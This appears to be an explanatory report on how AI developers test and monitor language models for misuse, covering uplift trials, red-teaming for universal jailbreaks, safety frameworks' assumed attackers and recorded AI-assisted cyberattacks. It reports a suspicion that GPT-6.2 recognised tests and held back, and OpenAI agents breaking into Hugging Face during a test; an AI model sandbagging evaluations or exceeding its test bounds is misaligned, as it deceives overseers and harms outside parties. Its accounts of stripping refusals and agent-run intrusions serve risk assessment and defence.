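# Testing and Monitoring Public Language Models, and the Attackers Developers Assume

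## What testing and monitoring of a public language model consist of

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to write answers to what users type. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and offer them to the public through chat products like ChatGPT and interfaces that other software can call. Knowledge of chemistry, biology and programming is much of what customers pay for, but a person planning an attack would want it too. Developers therefore test a model before release to learn how much it could help such a person and whether its protections would stop them. After release, they monitor for people trying to use the model for an attack.

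The subject here is deliberate misuse by users, such as asking for help with a weapon, a break-in or some other serious harm. Models can also do damage that nobody asked for. Developers test for that too, and often report both kinds of test in the same document, but tests for unrequested damage matter here only where they have changed how developers test and monitor for misuse.

Most of what outsiders know about these checks comes from system cards, the reports developers publish with a model to describe its tests and protections.

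### From the end of training to public use

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) is a good guide to testing and monitoring because its chapters follow the work nearly in order. It covers Sol, the strongest model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna.

The work starts with threat modelling, in which the developer and outside specialists sketch how an attack would unfold and where a model could help the attacker. They use the sketch to choose which of the model's abilities to test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of large developers, describes the common kinds of test. Testers can compare the new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model already considered safe, which takes days. They can test for one skill whose absence has so far held attackers back, such as laboratory technique, which takes from a few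 days to a couple of weeks. They can also give people a harmless task that stands in for a long part of an attack, and compare how far they get with and without the model. This last test is the most realistic, but it costs so much that developers may not be able to run it on every model.

That last kind of comparison measures uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with only the other tools available. For example, if 40 of 100 pupils solve a set of algebra problems with a textbook and a search engine, and 65 of 100 similar pupils solve it when they also have an AI homework tutor, the uplift is 25 percentage points.

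A low test score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the testers tried to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A model used as a tutor may fail a geometry problem on its first attempt but solve it when given a calculator and three attempts. Developers also keep test versions with most of the refusals removed, because a refusal would hide an ability that an attacker might reach by other means. Even with good elicitation, a low score does not prove that a model is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

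The developer then compares the results with its frontier safety framework, a published policy on which abilities require which protections. A school might have a similar policy for the tutor: if it ever writes essays that teachers cannot tell from a pupil's own, pupils may use it only in supervised lessons. The condition that triggers the protection is called a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches a "High" threshold before deploying it, and from a model that reaches "Critical" during development. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and judged that none was Critical in cybersecurity.

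In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the earlier GPT-5 could do this, but applied the High protections as a precaution.

A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits misuse, such as the tutor's refusal to write a pupil's essay. GPT-5.6 has several layers of safeguards. OpenAI trained the models to refuse dangerous requests. For Sol and Terra, it added classifiers, which are programs that sort harmful material from harmless. These classifiers read the model's internal activity as it writes and can cut an answer short. Other systems scan certain conversations and block unsafe output, and still others look for patterns visible only across many conversations.

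Testing these layers is separate from testing the model's abilities. The main method is red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. A teacher who poses as a lazy pupil, for example, is red-teaming the tutor. The red team looks for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to give help its safeguards should refuse. A wording that gets the tutor to produce the finished essay is a jailbreak, and it is a universal jailbreak if it also works for the history and physics homework. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing, equivalent to about eighty years on one standard chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. Human experts and outside testers also attacked the safeguards.

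Outside reviewers repeat some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-5.6's safeguards. Such reviewers are useful partly because their results can differ from the developer's. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's own biology tests of GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, showed very little progress over the previous model, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. That is a guess from mixed results, but a developer that ran only its own tests would not have seen the discrepancy.

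After testing, the developer decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group's advice can range from approval to a request for more tests or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The Frontier Model Forum says that others in the industry also separate the people who test from the people who decide, so that the testers are not under pressure to meet a launch date. Developers sometimes hold a model back. OpenAI did so with GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

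Testing continues after a model's release. OpenAI planned to keep the automated red-teaming of GPT-5.6 running for as long as the model was in use. When somebody reports a jailbreak, OpenAI's staff reproduce it, fix the gap and test again. The GPT-5.6 card also has chapters on acting against abusive users' accounts and giving trusted users wider access. For more serious incidents, a developer needs a way to stop the model completely. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI then tightened its controls at every stage. It can now cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

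### What the model can do, and what the product gives away

Capability tests examine what the model could do for an attacker if it had no safeguards, while safeguard tests examine what an attacker can get out of the product as the company sells it. Readers of system cards often mistake the results of one for the results of the other.

Many published figures measure neither ordinary use nor an attack on the full product, which makes them easy to misread. On a set of hard prompts about violent crime, GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable answers 93.4% of the time. OpenAI built the set from cases that earlier models had handled badly and ran it on the trained model without the classifiers that surround it in the product, so the figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT itself would fail on such requests. The card's main jailbreak test is also run without the full set of production safeguards, so it measures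 only one layer. Tests of the whole stack are needed to show what an attacker would face in ChatGPT. To estimate how often the model breaks policy in ordinary use, OpenAI took old ChatGPT conversations, had Sol write a new last reply to each, and counted the violations. It forecast, for example, that about 8.6 replies in 100,000 would break the harassment policy. That is an average over ordinary users, hardly any of whom are trying to get around the safeguards.

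A model can become better at hacking while the public product becomes less helpful for security work. In an internal test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI responded by tightening the default restrictions, and it concedes that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Researchers who look for flaws in order to fix them therefore get less help too.

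According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model sold as two products, with looser safeguards on Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A capability test of one is therefore in effect a test of both, but testing Fable's safeguards would reveal very little about what a Mythos customer could obtain.

A system card therefore needs to report both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The capability result shows how much harm a safeguard failure could cause: a leak of one answer in a thousand hardly matters if the model can't give dangerous help, but could matter a great deal if it can guide a user through making a weapon. The safeguard result shows how hard it is to get that help. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers each in its own part, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude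 Opus 5.5 also reports on both. In tests of the model as an agent (working through tasks on a computer) without the product's extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic also found its cyber safeguards about as robust as those on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1, and found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. The refusal result alone would leave a reader too worried, while the safeguard findings alone could reassure them too much, because whether testers find a jailbreak depends on how hard and how long they look.

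### One test result, two attackers

Both answers depend on which attacker the developer assumes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover vulnerabilities and produce parts of exploits, the code that takes advantage of them, but could not carry out an attack from start to finish on its own against a well-defended target.

The same test result can be more or less reassuring depending on the attacker. Suppose a model finds flaws but fails to combine them into a working attack. If the attacker is a teenager who has never broken into anything, this is fairly reassuring, provided the model can't coach him through combining them, because he can't do that himself or tell which flaws are usable. A criminal crew of five experienced programmers already knows how to combine flaws but spends months finding them. The model does that slow part for them, so its failure at the last step hardly hinders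 them.

An attacker's patience and money also affect how a score should be read. Zhang asks whether testers should allow a model five attempts at a task or a hundred. If a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the rest, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 10% for five attempts and about 87% for a hundred. The 10% figure applies to an attacker who gives up early or whose account the developer closes after the fifth attempt, while the 87% figure applies to one who has time, spare accounts and some way of telling a success from a failure.

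Testers rely on an assumption about the attacker when they design a test. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to match their elicitation to what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve, from people who rely on common jailbreaks to groups with the resources to remove the safety restrictions altogether. If the testers describe the attacker only vaguely, nobody can judge whether they tried hard enough.

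### Models that developers host and models that anyone can download

Most of the checks after release depend on GPT-5.6 running on computers that OpenAI controls. Users of such a hosted model send requests and receive answers, but never hold the model itself. The developer can see the traffic, tighten a classifier, close an account, and change or withdraw the model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists two updates from October 2026 that cover GPT-6 Luna, one of which also covers GPT-6 Sol, so an old system card may no longer describe the product on sale. However, the ability to reverse a release helps mainly against harm that builds up gradually, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, and much less against a sudden catastrophe. The developer also cannot take back an answer that somebody has already copied.

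With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, the numbers that training produced, and anyone may download them. This lets researchers study the model freely and makes power over the technology less concentrated, but the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model or recall it. As Zhang describes, an attacker with a copy can switch off the filters outside the model, train the refusals away and add harmful abilities, all in private. Anyone able to do this can use nearly all of the model's capabilities. Testers can therefore judge what such an attacker could do almost entirely from capability tests, run on a version that they have themselves stripped of its refusals and trained further.

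OpenAI faced this choice in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. On a test of practical laboratory know-how relevant to biological risk, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model at the time. Other open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Zhang reports that OpenAI's researchers concluded the release could still add to the biological capabilities available to attackers, and the company released the model.

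People keep finding better ways to get results out of a model, so an ability that nobody could reach at launch may be within reach months later. The developer of a hosted model can then test again and strengthen the safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model has to allow for later discoveries before the first download. That means leaving a margin between the level of ability its testers reached and the highest level it is prepared to release.

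## Writing down which attacker the tests assume

A developer has to decide whom it is guarding against before it can choose that margin or determine how strong the safeguards on a hosted model must be. Most of the large developers give at least part of their answer in their frontier safety frameworks. Zhang collected the twelve frameworks that developers had published by 21 April 2026 and copied out every phrase describing a person or group who might misuse a model for weapons or cyberattacks. The table summarizes these phrases. Its OpenAI row follows OpenAI's own documents of April 2025 and May 2026. The other rows use the wording Zhang recorded in April, which the developers may have changed since.

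| Developer and date of framework | Attacker for biological and chemical weapons | Attacker for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025, May 2026) | A "novice" for known weapons, an expert for new ones | 2025: nobody at the High level, "unilateral actors" at Critical. 2026: "small organizations" at the middle level |
| Anthropic (March and April 2026) | People with "basic technical backgrounds"; for new weapons, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and stronger groups | Nobody |
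| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
| Meta (April 2026) | From "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" to a well-resourced, highly skilled group | Nobody; the yardstick is what expert teams need a month or more to find |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | "Medium-skilled" people, and experts with a doctorate | From "low-skilled" to "well-resourced and expert" |
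| Amazon (February 2025) | "A non-subject matter expert" | "Moderately skilled", for example with an undergraduate's understanding of attacks |
| Magic (July 2024) | A non-expert or an expert | An expert; also a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| G42 (February 2025) | Someone with "only introductory biology experience" | "A determined actor" |
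| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia, xAI | Nobody | Nobody |

Only Magic specifies a budget and a deadline for its attacker. Hardly any developers describe the attacker's skill with AI, as opposed to biology or hacking. G42 comes closest, mentioning prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and agent tools. Most of the descriptions would cover both a microbiologist who has only typed questions into ChatGPT and one who can retrain a downloaded model, though the two pose different threats.

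The survey also leaves out every developer without a framework. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of the main developers of open-weight models, have published almost nothing about the attackers they assume, according to Zhang, even though they can't withdraw a model once they release it.

### How the wording sets the threshold

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help than unlimited use of 2021 tools would, and that help enables the novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can create a known or new threat with no human involved. The attacker's training is therefore part of the threshold, and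 a model that can guide an expert through a known process but can't enable a novice to complete it has not reached High.

Companies mean different things by "basic". Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as its example of a basic technical background, so a new biology graduate fits its description. Microsoft gives the same kind of education as an example of medium skill. OpenAI would probably class the graduate as a novice, but its definition has no upper limit that would settle it.

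Amazon's study would have excluded her. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) set a maximum level of training for participants in each of its four fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and a minimum in every field except nuclear. In biology, participants needed at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics, and a course in nutrition or ecology did not count. They could be working towards a biology degree but could not have finished one. If a model helped recent graduates but nobody with less training, Amazon's test would miss it, while Anthropic would be looking at the people it had described.

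The disagreement is reversed for a physics graduate who has never taken a biology course. He still fits Anthropic's example but falls below Amazon's minimum.

The descriptions of stronger attackers are vaguer still. "Moderately resourced expert-backed teams" could have $100,000 or $5 million, and their experts could do the work or only answer questions by phone. This vagueness has already mattered. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Judging how much a model adds to such a programme requires knowing what the programme could already do, which depends largely on its resources.

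In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements. It sorts models into three tiers. The lowest includes models that give experts minor uplift or lower barriers for them, the middle repeats the definition of a novice and the 2021 baseline, and the highest covers models that help experts develop new threats. Oddly, a model that greatly sped up an expert's work on a *known* threat has no obvious place above the lowest tier. OpenAI could reply that such a model would almost certainly help novices too and so reach the middle tier. That may be true, but developers would need to test the model on novices to show it.

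For cyberattacks, the same document now specifies an attacker. In 2025, OpenAI set the High threshold at a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The 2026 version keeps nearly the same wording but adds "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" before it. This gives testers a starting point that the older wording lacked, since they can now at least ask what a small organisation could do without the model.

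The level of harm a developer counts as serious also affects which attackers it has to consider. The Preparedness Framework covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Governance Framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and the Amazon study used scenarios with at least 100 casualties. A lone attacker is much more likely to cause 50 deaths than thousands, so a developer that sets a lower threshold has to consider more attackers, including weaker ones.

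### Compared with which tools

Uplift is the difference a model makes to what an attacker can do, so its size depends on what the attacker would have used instead. OpenAI set its baseline at what was available in 2021, the last full year before ChatGPT. It also tracks a danger only if the attacker could not already cause the harm at the same scale or cost with existing tools, and it gives 2021 as an example date for those tools. Gupta and colleagues compare the model with other publicly available research and tools, such as internet search and forums. They name no year, so their baseline can change as public tools improve.

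In the homework tutor example, suppose 40 of 100 pupils solve a problem set with the tools of 2021, and three tutors released one after another raise the number to 48, 56 and 64. A school requires supervision for any tutor with an uplift of 10 points or more. If the school compares each tutor with the best tool already on sale, each adds 8 points and none needs supervision. If it uses the 2021 tools as the baseline instead, the second tutor adds 16 points and needs supervision.

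A fixed baseline catches this slow accumulation, but it also counts help that attackers can get elsewhere against a new model. If a rival's model already gives the same answers to anyone who asks, holding back the new one protects nobody. That argument is fair for a single release, but if every developer relies on it, each can add 8 points and still justify its release. Open-weight releases make this worse because each one permanently raises the moving baseline.

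A 2021 baseline is also hard to recreate. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and many potential trial participants have spent years learning from chatbots. In the Amazon study, the participants without the model had a traditional search engine, which is closer to OpenAI's baseline than the study's own definition requires. A system card that reports uplift should therefore list what the comparison group had access to.

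### Whether OpenAI has replaced its framework

OpenAI has said it will change its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that it "will evolve" the framework, but gave no date. The word "rewrite" comes from press coverage such as Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), which also says that most of the framework dates from December 2023, although OpenAI issued its second version in April 2025.

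As of November 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the definitions in that version still apply. When OpenAI published the Governance Framework in May, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, it judged Astra against the existing Critical threshold and linked to the 2025 update. Its November account of how it manages risk describes new steps, such as safety cases (written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough), but OpenAI could add those without changing the thresholds.

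A new version might not change the assumptions about novices and the tools of 2021. The August announcement covers monitoring models during training, keeping them contained and making them behave as intended. These measures protect against damage a model does without being asked, and nothing in the announcement concerns either assumption.

### Six attributes instead of one label

To avoid vague labels, Zhang breaks the attacker into six attributes and gives each a scale. Five of the scales have five tiers and one has four. The table lists the tiers from lowest to highest and shows where two invented attackers fall on each scale, a student working alone and a team of fifteen with expert members and outside funding.

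| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest | Lone student | Funded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Prompts an existing product; runs a model independently; builds tools and workflows around models; alters a model's parameters; makes breakthroughs | 1: a chatbot subscription | 4: can fine-tune a model |
| Prior domain knowledge | None; knows the concepts and can follow a protocol; can plan an approach; carries out and troubleshoots work unaided; mastery | 2: second-year biology | 4: several doctorates |
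| Organisation | One person or a tiny cluster; about 4–12 people; 12–30 with defined roles; 30–100 under central command; a larger institution | 1: alone | 3: fifteen people with set roles |
| Infrastructure | Public resources; restricted or institutional access; own purpose-built facilities; large-scale facilities | 1: a laptop and a kitchen | 3: a private laboratory |
| Money | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more | 1: $500 | 4: $3 million |
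| Time | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer | 4: 60 days | 5: 360 days |

Separate scales are useful because real people can rank high on one and low on another. The student is near the bottom on every scale except patience. A tester who knew only that the student was "low-skilled" might allow an afternoon for a task on which the student would spend two months.

Zhang took the attributes from earlier work on terrorism, biosecurity and computer security, and based the money tiers partly on what past attackers spent. The time tiers are less well supported because they measure different stages of an attack. The tiers for physical attacks use the time terrorists spent planning, while those for cyberattacks use the time intruders spent inside a network before anyone noticed. Zhang acknowledges this and treats both as rough proxies.

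The taxonomy is a master's capstone from Tsinghua University, and there is no record yet of a developer using it to design a test. Zhang checked it against a published list of conditions for a good taxonomy, but he was assessing his own work. The tiers also seem harder to apply than they look. One of Zhang's two example profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher with little experience of AI beyond consumer products, who should be in the lowest tier for technical sophistication. Zhang puts the researcher in the second tier, which is for people who run their own models. The other profile is a criminal group with "intermediate technical fluency", which he places in the third tier, although he calls the second tier Intermediate. Slips like these would change a test. Participants would need a model running on their own machines if the graduate belonged in the second tier, but an ordinary chatbot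 if the graduate belonged in the lowest. It would be easy to find out how common such slips are by giving several testers the same ten written descriptions and counting how often they choose the same tiers.

The number of possible profiles is another limit. Five five-point scales and one four-point scale make 12,500 combinations, and a developer can test only a handful. Developers can use the taxonomy to describe the attackers they have chosen, but not to decide which to choose.

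### From a profile to a test

Zhang explains what each attribute should change in a test but gives no figures for attempts or days. The invented figures below show how a tester could turn the two profiles into test settings. The task is harmless laboratory work that stands in for one stage of an attack. Each attempt costs $100 in materials and takes ten days.

**Attempts.** The number of tries an attacker gets is whichever runs out first, money or time:

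*n* = the smaller of (money ÷ cost per try) and (days ÷ days per try × number of workbenches)

The student can pay for 500 ÷ 100 = 5 tries and has time for 60 ÷ 10 = 6, so *n* is 5. The team could pay for thousands of tries, but with six workbenches it has time for only 360 ÷ 10 × 6 = 216. At the earlier example's 2% success rate, the student has about a 10% chance of at least one success and the team about 99%.

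This calculation overstates the team's chances if the model makes the same mistake every time, because the tries are then not independent and 216 tries are no more likely to succeed than one. It also understates them, because experts learn from failures and correct the instructions, so their chance per try should rise above 2%. For tasks done entirely on a computer, a hundred answers are useful only to someone who can tell which one is right. If a student can't tell, the test should give him credit only for the answer he would have picked.

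**Days.** Two hours an evening for 60 days is 120 hours, or fifteen working days. A trial with students could run that long, and Zhang advises leaving extra time at the start for participants to get used to the set-up. The fifteen-person team's year comes to well over 3,000 working days, which no developer will reproduce before a launch. Testers can instead test one stage of the work on its own and give participants everything such a team would already know or have finished, as Zhang also recommends. They should then treat the result as a minimum and allow for what a year of practice would add.

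The student's only tools are the public product and web search. The team gets the specialist software and laboratory equipment in its profile, and programs that let the model work through long tasks. The testers should write down how their set-up matches the profile, because a model that lacks the right software can appear to lack an ability.

**Fine-tuning.** For a hosted model, the student's test needs no fine-tuning, but it should include the jailbreaks he can copy from the internet. The team's test should include whatever fine-tuning the developer sells to customers. With an open-weight model, the two tests differ less, because somebody else can strip out the refusals and put the result online for the student to use. His low skill with AI is then no protection, so testers should give the people standing in for him a stripped model too.

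Second-year biology students can play the student attacker in the tests. For the team, the developer needs people with doctorates, working together over many sessions with someone who can retrain a model. Zhang argues that the graduate researcher already has the knowledge, so a quiz on biology facts would reveal little about what the model adds for him, and a long planning task would be a better test.

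Zhang proposes that developers put such profiles in their frameworks, explain in each system card how the tests match them, and let an outside auditor check both. A public registry would record each profile before the results are known. This timing matters most, because a developer that sees the results first can always decide that the participants who succeeded were more skilled than the attacker it had in mind. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for a similar reason.

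Developers who worry about different attackers wouldn't have to agree on one to use the same scales. Two companies could choose quite different profiles, and readers would still be able to see that their results are about different kinds of people. Zhang draws a comparison with ratings of companies' environmental and social records, where six agencies each chose their own attributes and their scores correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71.

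### Novices or experts

Even with good scales, a developer has to choose which attackers to test for, and the table of frameworks shows that companies choose differently. Gupta and colleagues tested people with a little training. They excluded anyone with medium or high skill, and also anyone with no training, except in the nuclear field, where they set no minimum. They based this choice on the developers' frameworks, which they read as largely requiring the users in an uplift study to be non-experts. This explains the choice but doesn't quite justify it, because the developers wrote those requirements themselves.

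Developers have a good reason to leave people with no training out of their tests. Given the same help, someone who has taken a microbiology course will usually get further than someone who has not, so testing trained people should reveal a danger earlier. The safeguards added in response then apply to everyone. Developers lose little by not testing untrained people, except an idea of how many more people might be able to obtain a weapon with the next model's help.

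But the same argument also counts against leaving out skilled attackers. If a little training lets people make use of a model sooner, a lot of training should let them do so sooner still. An expert can spot a wrong answer and fill in a step the model skipped, while a novice needs nearly every step to be right. OpenAI's tiers fit this order, with minor help to experts at the bottom and decisive help to novices one level up. Zhang's account of Anthropic's tests on Claude Opus 4.6 fits it too. The model seemed to multiply a researcher's efforts without producing truly new insights, which is already useful to someone with a research plan but not much use to someone without one.

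Experts probably reach a working result first, but novices can gain more from a model because they have more to learn. In a March 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only internet search. Experts would have known many of the answers beforehand. A developer that looks only for a large difference between people with and without model access will tend to find it among novices, even if experts are closer to doing real damage.

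Whether help to experts also *matters* more depends on numbers that nobody has. The number of successful attacks a model adds is roughly the number of people who try multiplied by the increase in each one's chance of success. If 100 novices try and the model raises each one's chance from zero to 0.1%, it adds 0.1 attacks. If two experts try and the model raises each one's chance from 20% to 25%, it also adds 0.1. Help to the experts would then matter ten times as much if their attack killed ten times as many people, and not at all if there were no such experts. Records of past attacks can narrow down how many people of each kind try, but they come from a time when novices had much less help.

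The usual argument that a model changes little for experts, because they could build a weapon anyway, is strongest for known weapons and for people who have built one before. Very few people have. Zhang draws on the work of Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied weapons programmes and distinguished true experts from "sub-experts", people with advanced theoretical knowledge but no practical experience of making weapons. She found that a lack of hands-on know-how, which is hard to write down, held programmes back. A person with a doctorate can therefore still lack a lot of know-how that a model could provide. Such people are above Amazon's maximum, and OpenAI's scheme doesn't make clear whether they are novices or experts.

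Developers also test novices for a practical reason, which is that an improvement is easier to detect from a low starting point. By the standard formula for comparing two groups (5% significance, 80% power), a trial needs about 140 people per group to detect a rise in success from 5% to 15%, but about 385 to detect a rise from 50% to 60%. Undergraduates are easy to recruit, but few developers could find 770 virologists who are free for two weeks.

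Developers should still test experts, but that is a reason to test them differently. A dozen specialists who work with the model for some weeks can't produce a precise estimate of uplift, but they can report where it saved them time and which of its mistakes they had to correct. A developer could use such a panel as an early warning, and run the larger trial on people with a little training to decide what the general public may access. The first people to add are those between these two groups, from new graduates to doctoral students. They know enough to use an incomplete answer, there are many of them, and Amazon's entry rules exclude most of them.

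## Checking the assumed attacker against recorded misuse

Testers can check the attacker they assume against the people companies have caught. Anthropic, Google and Amazon publish threat reports that describe how criminals, spies and others used AI models and what the company did to stop them. Most of the detailed cases are cyberattacks. Some attackers were already skilled and used the model to work faster, while others had little skill and relied on the model to make up for it. In the most automated cases, the model carried out most of the attack.

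### Speed for skilled attackers

The most experienced attackers in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) are probably the Russian spies it calls GTG-20006. Anthropic's evidence matches public reporting that links them to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. They used AI to set up phishing sites, run commands on victims' systems and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected their malware, AI agents rewrote the code until the product no longer detected it. People still chose each target and adjusted the automated steps.

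The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic's investigators found the group among Claude's users, but the company does not explain how they first detected it. The spies could presumably have rewritten their malware themselves, as such groups have long done. Rewriting it used to take time, which gave defenders a break after each discovery, but AI removed much of that delay.

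The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a criminal case that is harder to classify. Prominent cybercriminals planned to attack many organisations at once through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about. The flaw let anyone with a valid password skip the second login step on a popular administration tool. Google found the exploit and alerted the maker, which may have prevented the attack. Google is highly confident that a model helped to find and exploit the flaw, because the code had tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. It does not believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini. It is unclear from the code whether they could have written it unaided, so the model may have saved them time or supplied knowledge they lacked.

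### Missing skill for unskilled attackers

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the clearest case of an unskilled attacker. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or very small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These devices protect the edge of company networks. Amazon's investigators rated the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium.

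At least two commercial models wrote the attacker's tools and step-by-step plans. The attacker used them, along with standard hacking software, against devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. At several organisations, the attacker copied the complete database of staff passwords and also targeted backup servers, which criminals often do before they lock a victim's files for ransom.

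Even with the models' help, the attacker could not compile custom exploits or work out why an attempt had failed, and struggled whenever a network differed from the plan. The attacker's notes record repeated failures, after which the attacker usually moved on to an easier victim. Amazon could read the notes because the attacker had left them unencrypted on a publicly accessible server.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes another such attacker, a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Buyers could use the ransomware without ever opening a chatbot, so a developer that considers only the skill of its own users will overlook them.

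### Most of the operation

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign by GTG-1002, a group it suspects of working for a state. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to open-source hacking tools. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Claude then ran the commands itself, moved from one stage of the attack to the next and decided what data to collect. The group's main contribution was the system that made this possible. It broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries before Anthropic stopped it.

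Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators identified them. One group, GTG-1002, used 30 known attack techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several accounts that Anthropic rated low-risk used more than 30. Counting techniques would therefore not have singled the group out. The group was more dangerous because its software let Claude link the techniques without waiting for a person.

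Building that software took skill in 2025. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, anyone could download frameworks that did much of the same job, and several of the groups it caught were using them or modified versions.

One of these users was GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist working alone. In the spring of 2026 the activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations in Europe, and broke into at least 14. Claude helped write an exploit for an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and AI agents searched for weaknesses and checked one another's findings. The activist took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and published a search service where anyone could look up by name people affiliated with a political movement. Anthropic detected the activity and presents the case as an example of AI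 giving low-level activists the abilities of much stronger groups. But the activist also built a custom scanner and directed a team of agents, so "low-level" may understate what this person already knew.

The newest reports describe even less human involvement. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that, as of September 2026, Google had seen agents plan and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours, but had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. Google's November report describes attackers whose agents compare software before and after an update, work out which flaw the update fixed and build an attack on anyone who has not installed it. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that Google linked one framework that works without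 a human to activity against French websites. This automation covers finding and exploiting flaws, but in the cases Anthropic published in September, people were still heavily involved in choosing the victims, reviewing the results and making money from them.

### How recorded attackers compare with the frameworks

The lone attackers fit some frameworks' descriptions but not others. Amazon's "moderately skilled" attacker is close to the person behind the FortiGate campaign. Google DeepMind's "well-resourced state actors" would cover GTG-20006 and GTG-1002, but not the activist or the FortiGate attacker. When Zhang surveyed the frameworks in April 2026, Anthropic's framework named no attacker for cyberattacks, although the company had already published several detailed cases.

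Magic named a talented undergraduate as an attacker, and Anthropic has since caught a group in the Chinese city of Changsha that included two engineering undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. The group's agents searched for flaws in security products around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group targeted about fifty organisations. Many tests leave out people like these students, who are more skilled than novices but less skilled than experts.

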